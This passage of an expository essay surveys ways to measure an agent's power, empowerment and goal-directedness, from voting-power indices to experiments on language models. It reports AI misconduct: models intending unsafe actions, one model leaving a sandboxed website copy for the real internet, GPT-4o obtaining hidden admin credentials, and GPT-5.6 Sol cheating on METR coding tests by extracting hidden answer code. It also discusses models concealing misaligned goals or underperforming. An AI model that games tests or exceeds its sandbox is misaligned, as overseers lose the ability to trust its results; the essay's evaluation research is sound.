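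Napel and Widgrén also objected to Braham and Holler's treatment of phobias. On Braham and Holler's account, a claustrophobic person who never takes the lift has lost an option, while someone who avoids the lift for exercise still has it. But a strong dislike shades gradually into a phobia, with no natural point at which the option should disappear. Similarly, although a salt is either soluble or not, some salts dissolve more easily than others. An index has to measure degrees, so Napel and Widgrén would give more weight to situations that are more likely to arise.

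Braham and Holler responded in the same volume of the journal with *Power and Preferences Again* (2005). The two sides already agreed on much. Napel and Widgrén accepted that power isn't the utility a player gets, and that one voter's wishes can be ignored in a large election, where nobody reacts to them. Braham and Holler had limited their claim to a player's own preferences, leaving aside everyone else's.

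The lift argument matters less to someone who can replace a system's goal, since a new goal could remove a dislike or a phobia. The Gaddafi argument is stronger. Suppose guards let the versatile contented agent use the eight-position lever because they know that anything from X4 up satisfies it. If its goal changes and nobody notices, it controls all eight positions and has 3 bits of empowerment, but if the guards find out, they lock the lever and it has 0. Someone who measures empowerment without using the agent's preferences therefore still has to decide what other people believe about those preferences.

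Napel and Widgrén thought it was often unrealistic to credit a player with options that depend on surprising others. That is reasonable for a committee whose members know each other well. But for someone worried that a system's goal has changed without anyone noticing, the higher figure, which counts those options, is the useful one.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, rejected Braham and Holler's argument from the meaning of "power", saying that the two had only chosen a definition. They also asked why anyone should care what a player could do if doing it would be irrational. Their own index measures how close results come to what a player wants.

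In one example, three legislators, A, B and C, vote in that order on raising their own pay, and the raise needs two votes to pass. Each legislator values voting against a raise that passes at 2, voting for one that passes at 1, voting against one that fails at 0, and voting for one that fails at −1. The Banzhaf index rates the three equally. But A can vote against the raise, knowing that B and C will then both vote for it so that it passes, which gives A 2 and the others 1.

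The example shows that the order of voting matters, which the Banzhaf index doesn't account for. It doesn't show that A has more power over the raise. If A votes for the raise instead, B then votes against it and C votes for it, so it still passes. Given what B and C want, A can decide how A's vote will look to constituents but not whether the raise passes. A is more successful than the others, and Braham and Holler were right to distinguish success from power.

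The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg average their index over many possible combinations of preferences, and compare each player with a dummy who has no vote, to remove the effect of luck. They too say that power lies in the rules, not in how one particular game goes. Their index uses preferences but doesn't depend on the players' actual preferences, and the 2012 commenter asked only for that independence.

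### Deciding which differences count

Every measure in this section requires someone to decide which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the example of turning a page in a book. Using the left hand or the right leads to the same outcome if only the visible page matters, but to different outcomes if the feeling in each hand matters too.

Their solution was to count only the differences that the agent's own sensors can detect. If you can make a certain neuron fire but could never perceive it firing, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see it. The measurer doesn't have to decide which differences count, but the measure can miss power over other people. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Pushing the box adds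 nothing to the robot's score, even if the box is blocking a fire exit. Giving the robot a camera would raise its score without making it any better at moving boxes.

A measurer can instead use her own instruments and choose what they record. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines a "sensor" as a mathematical filter that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Choosing that filter can make the measurement depend on the agent's preferences again. If the versatile contented agent cares only whether the outcome is X4 or better, a filter that records only this has two possible readings, and the agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1, the same ceiling it had under Yudkowsky's formula.

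Dividing results more finely raises the score only when the system controls the finer differences. Suppose X7 comes in ten slightly different versions. If the lever produces one of them at random, empowerment stays at 3 bits, because the version carries no extra information about the action. If the system can choose the version, it can choose among 17 results and scores 4.09 bits. Empowerment lacks the baseline probabilities that compensate for such splits in Yudkowsky's formula, so the measurer has to decide whether the versions are different enough to count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* includes a "resolution convention" among the things that determine a system's empowerment.

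The choice of which outcomes to count as different can outweigh everything else in the score. A prisoner with a pencil can fill a page with 1,000 letters in any order, which gives him about 4,700 bits if every different page counts as a different outcome. A general who can only decide whether to start a war has at most 1 bit. Describing the war in more detail doesn't raise her score, because a choice between two actions can never carry more than 1 bit. The general scores higher only if the measurer treats all the prisoner's pages as the same outcome, and the measurer's reason for doing so would be that the war matters and the differences between the pages don't. Researchers who estimate empowerment for language models must also decide whether different wordings of a text count as different outcomes.

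So a count of options depends on somebody's values, but they needn't be the system's. The measurer can divide outcomes according to what matters to the people the system might affect, and keep that division when the system's goal changes. The score then meets the 2012 commenter's condition, although a measurer with different concerns might rank the same systems differently.

Some rankings stay the same however the measurer divides outcomes, just as some stay the same however goals are weighted. If one system has every action that another has, with the same effects, its empowerment is at least as high whichever differences she counts. Neither the prisoner nor the general has all of the other's actions, and their ranking depends entirely on which differences she counts.

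## Experiments that separate what an AI system can do from what it does

Researchers have tried versions of these measures on working programs, from simple learning algorithms to language models.

### Scoring agents in random environments

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, so in 2011 Legg and Veness estimated it from a sample of environments. They generated programs at random, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Every extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it, so the sampling favoured simpler environments without added weights.

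The programs ran on a reference machine based on BF, a programming language with eight commands. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol, and discarded programs that ran too long, couldn't read the agent's actions, or couldn't produce output. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed. An agent that averages 30 in the normal version and −10 in the reversed one scores 10. An agent that ignores rewards, such as the coin-guarding AI system, averages 0, the same as one that acts at random.

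Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order the two researchers expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracks the average reward for each action and ignores everything else it observes. Three versions of Q-learning, which learns how good each action is in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead, scored highest.

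Scores were lower in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI do more planning before each action, its score rose consistently.

The choice of reference machine made little difference within the range Legg and Veness tried. They changed the number of symbols the machine could use from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation in its output, and allowed longer computations. Agents did learn more slowly with more symbols. But these were small changes to one machine, and they described their evidence as a single data point. They expected a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, to favour agents that are good with lists. The experiment doesn't rule out the drastic reversals that Leike and Hutter later constructed.

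### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Legg and Veness knew what their agents were supposed to maximize. An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can instead ask how well different goals predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues built a measure on this idea, which they took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or right end. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone with no theory about the mouse would give each direction a probability of 1/2. Someone who supposes that it wants the cheese but makes mistakes can give the correct direction a probability of 0.8. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability:

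0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always goes the other way both score 1 bit, because under this measure, doing as badly as possible at a goal is as good evidence that the goal matters to the system as doing as well as possible.

If an observer knows the utility function, she considers agents at every level of success that are otherwise as random as possible, and uses the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. If she doesn't know the utility function, she also searches a family of possible ones. Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

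MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them, and on 30% of moves the wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. They calculated the best behaviour for goals covering one to four squares. The scores below use natural logarithms, so each unit equals 1.44 bits.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
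|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column has the same problem as the ranking score for a contented agent. The agent behaves optimally in every row, but its score for four squares is half its score for one, because more ways of behaving would satisfy the easier goal. The last column stays fairly steady. An agent with a large goal still heads for the nearest part of it, so a goal containing only those squares predicts its path just as well and is harder to reach by accident. (In the first row, the search found a goal that fits worse than the stated one. The method guarantees only a lower limit on the best possible score.)

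Searching for a better-fitting goal therefore recovers much of the credit that the agent loses when its goal is easy. But that credit is for reaching the nearest squares, which the agent actually did, and abilities it never uses add nothing, as with Kosoy's measure.

The measure also depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes. When MacDermott and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the stated goal and 26.1 for the best-fitting one. At 50%, it scored 0.2 and 2.9. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep for an agent that still acts optimally nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that the measure assumes serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas an agent acting at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour.

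These experiments used one small grid, and the calculation may be impractical for large problems. The result also depends on which variables the observer thinks the goal might concern. A system could score well on the goal of behaving exactly as it does. To prevent this, MacDermott and colleagues leave the system's actions out of the possible goals, whereas Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal from the score. MacDermott and colleagues add that scoring a language model on goals about its own text would provide little information. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if a different first step takes them to different parts of the environment.

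*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this definition, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also argues that looking for goals inside a model doesn't solve the problem. MacDermott and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism, since they describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The score therefore depends on which variables are chosen, but two observers who choose the same variables can still check each other's results.

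*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts more emphasis on the risk of relying on behaviour alone, because a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well while doing so is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. In the tests, a language model navigates grids that vary in size and number of obstacles, and the researchers compare its moves with the best possible ones. Its performance fell on harder grids but held up when the researchers changed a grid without changing its difficulty. An observer who saw only the failures on hard grids could easily mistake a lack of ability for a lack of interest in the goal.

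### Comparing a whole task with its parts

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

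The predicted result is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Researchers estimate this by testing the model on each part of the task separately.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% per reading. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of nine by about 0.27 cm. The researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its error. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

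With four blocks, picking two at random gives an average tower of 15 cm, and always picking the tallest two gives 17 cm. Suppose the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is its gain over random picking divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well on the whole task as its measuring allows.

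| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the tallest two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Make the same division and build the towers | The same three, and building |
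| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build two equal towers | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the researchers made building harder by replacing 20% of actions with random ones and adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of the replies.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models fell short of the prediction on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was too small to be certain.

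The models usually measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so, and its towers were worse than they could have been. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had a different problem. They were almost perfect at building towers they were told to build, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

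A long conversation can also make a language model less accurate. To test this explanation, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they handled the whole task on their own, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its performance remained well below the prediction.

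The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable feature of a model, although all the evidence comes from stacking blocks. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models, most of which reason this way.

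This experiment comes closest to the distinction the 2012 commenter wanted, because it scores a model's ability separately from how much of that ability the model uses. The experiment is possible because a language model takes its goal from a prompt, so changing the goal is as easy as giving Flint's robot new coordinates for the vase. But the prediction of what a model can do on the whole task is based on how it performs on the subtasks. A model may do worse than it could on every test, including the subtasks, and would then appear to be using all its ability. The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the subtasks, and that the whole task doesn't motivate it more than the subtasks do. A model that measures each block only once may also be following another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

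*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch, in which models try to do things they can't. The researchers gave computer-operating models tasks where they should have noticed that the request was unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the models showed an intention to proceed in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, showed it in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases but carried it out in only 21.1% and 17.7%. If the researchers had recorded only completed actions, these two would have looked safer than they were. A more capable model with the same intentions would do more harm.

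### Estimating the empowerment of language models

Testing the parts of a task still requires a researcher to design the task. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated how much a model's actions influence later states, using a calculation that doesn't include goals or rewards.

The main difficulty is that a model acts on text, and many different sentences can describe the same situation. An estimator that treats every new wording as a new state gets the probabilities wrong. Song and colleagues therefore convert each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They train a neural network to pick out which of several later observations followed from a given observation, both with and without the action as input. The estimate is how much higher the network scores the true later observation when it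 is given the action.

The researchers checked the method on a small grid game with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. In both games, they could also calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means that both put the situations in the same order. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, the typical error from direct counting was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for the new method.

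Empowerment also rose and fell with success. When the researchers stopped asking models to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle, and the models earned less reward. On WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward across four models was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites. It was only 0.39 over all the WebArena results together, but simpler measures, such as the number of different pages a model visited, correlated even less with reward.

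High estimated empowerment didn't always go with success at the task. On the fourth site, a shop, models with more empowerment didn't earn more, perhaps because the difficult part was reasoning about prices. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high empowerment but did badly. In 40% of its attempts, it left the copy and browsed the real internet. In a test of customer service for a shop, the models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, and the smaller models had more empowerment because they invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

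*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives a general reason why a result can carry information about a request without satisfying it. Relabelling the outcomes leaves the information unchanged but can reduce the rate of success to zero. Suppose an agent produces X1 when someone asks for X0, X2 when they ask for X1, and so on, with X0 when they ask for X7. They never get what they asked for, but the result reveals exactly what it was, which is 3 bits of information.

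The estimate also depends on goals more than its formula suggests, because Song and colleagues use the actions the model actually takes instead of the mix of actions that would carry the most information. A model that always did the same thing in the same situation, like the versatile contented agent that always moves to X4, would score 0. Song and colleagues got varied actions by giving the models many different goals. The method doesn't need anyone to grade the results, but it can't detect an ability that no prompt brings out.

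Estimated empowerment may be more useful for noticing when a system gains influence. Song and colleagues changed one website so that a model had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page before it could start work. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects approximation error.) The estimate rose even though the task gave no reward for logging in, so an overseer could look for such jumps without listing every kind of access in advance.

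### When a model cheats

Whether a model succeeded can depend on whose ranking of outcomes the measurer uses. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

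METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
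|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length. It succeeds honestly four times, succeeds by cheating three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below the 50% threshold, so whether tasks of this length fall within the model's time horizon depends on how evaluators count cheating.

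METR's usual rule makes sense for testing whether a model can do the software work as instructed. Someone worried about break-ins might score the same results differently, because extracting hidden code also takes skill. But no scoring method shows whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, much as the ranking score underrates an agent that is content to stop at X4. Counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

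METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so repeating the tasks with different wording might narrow the range. It didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.
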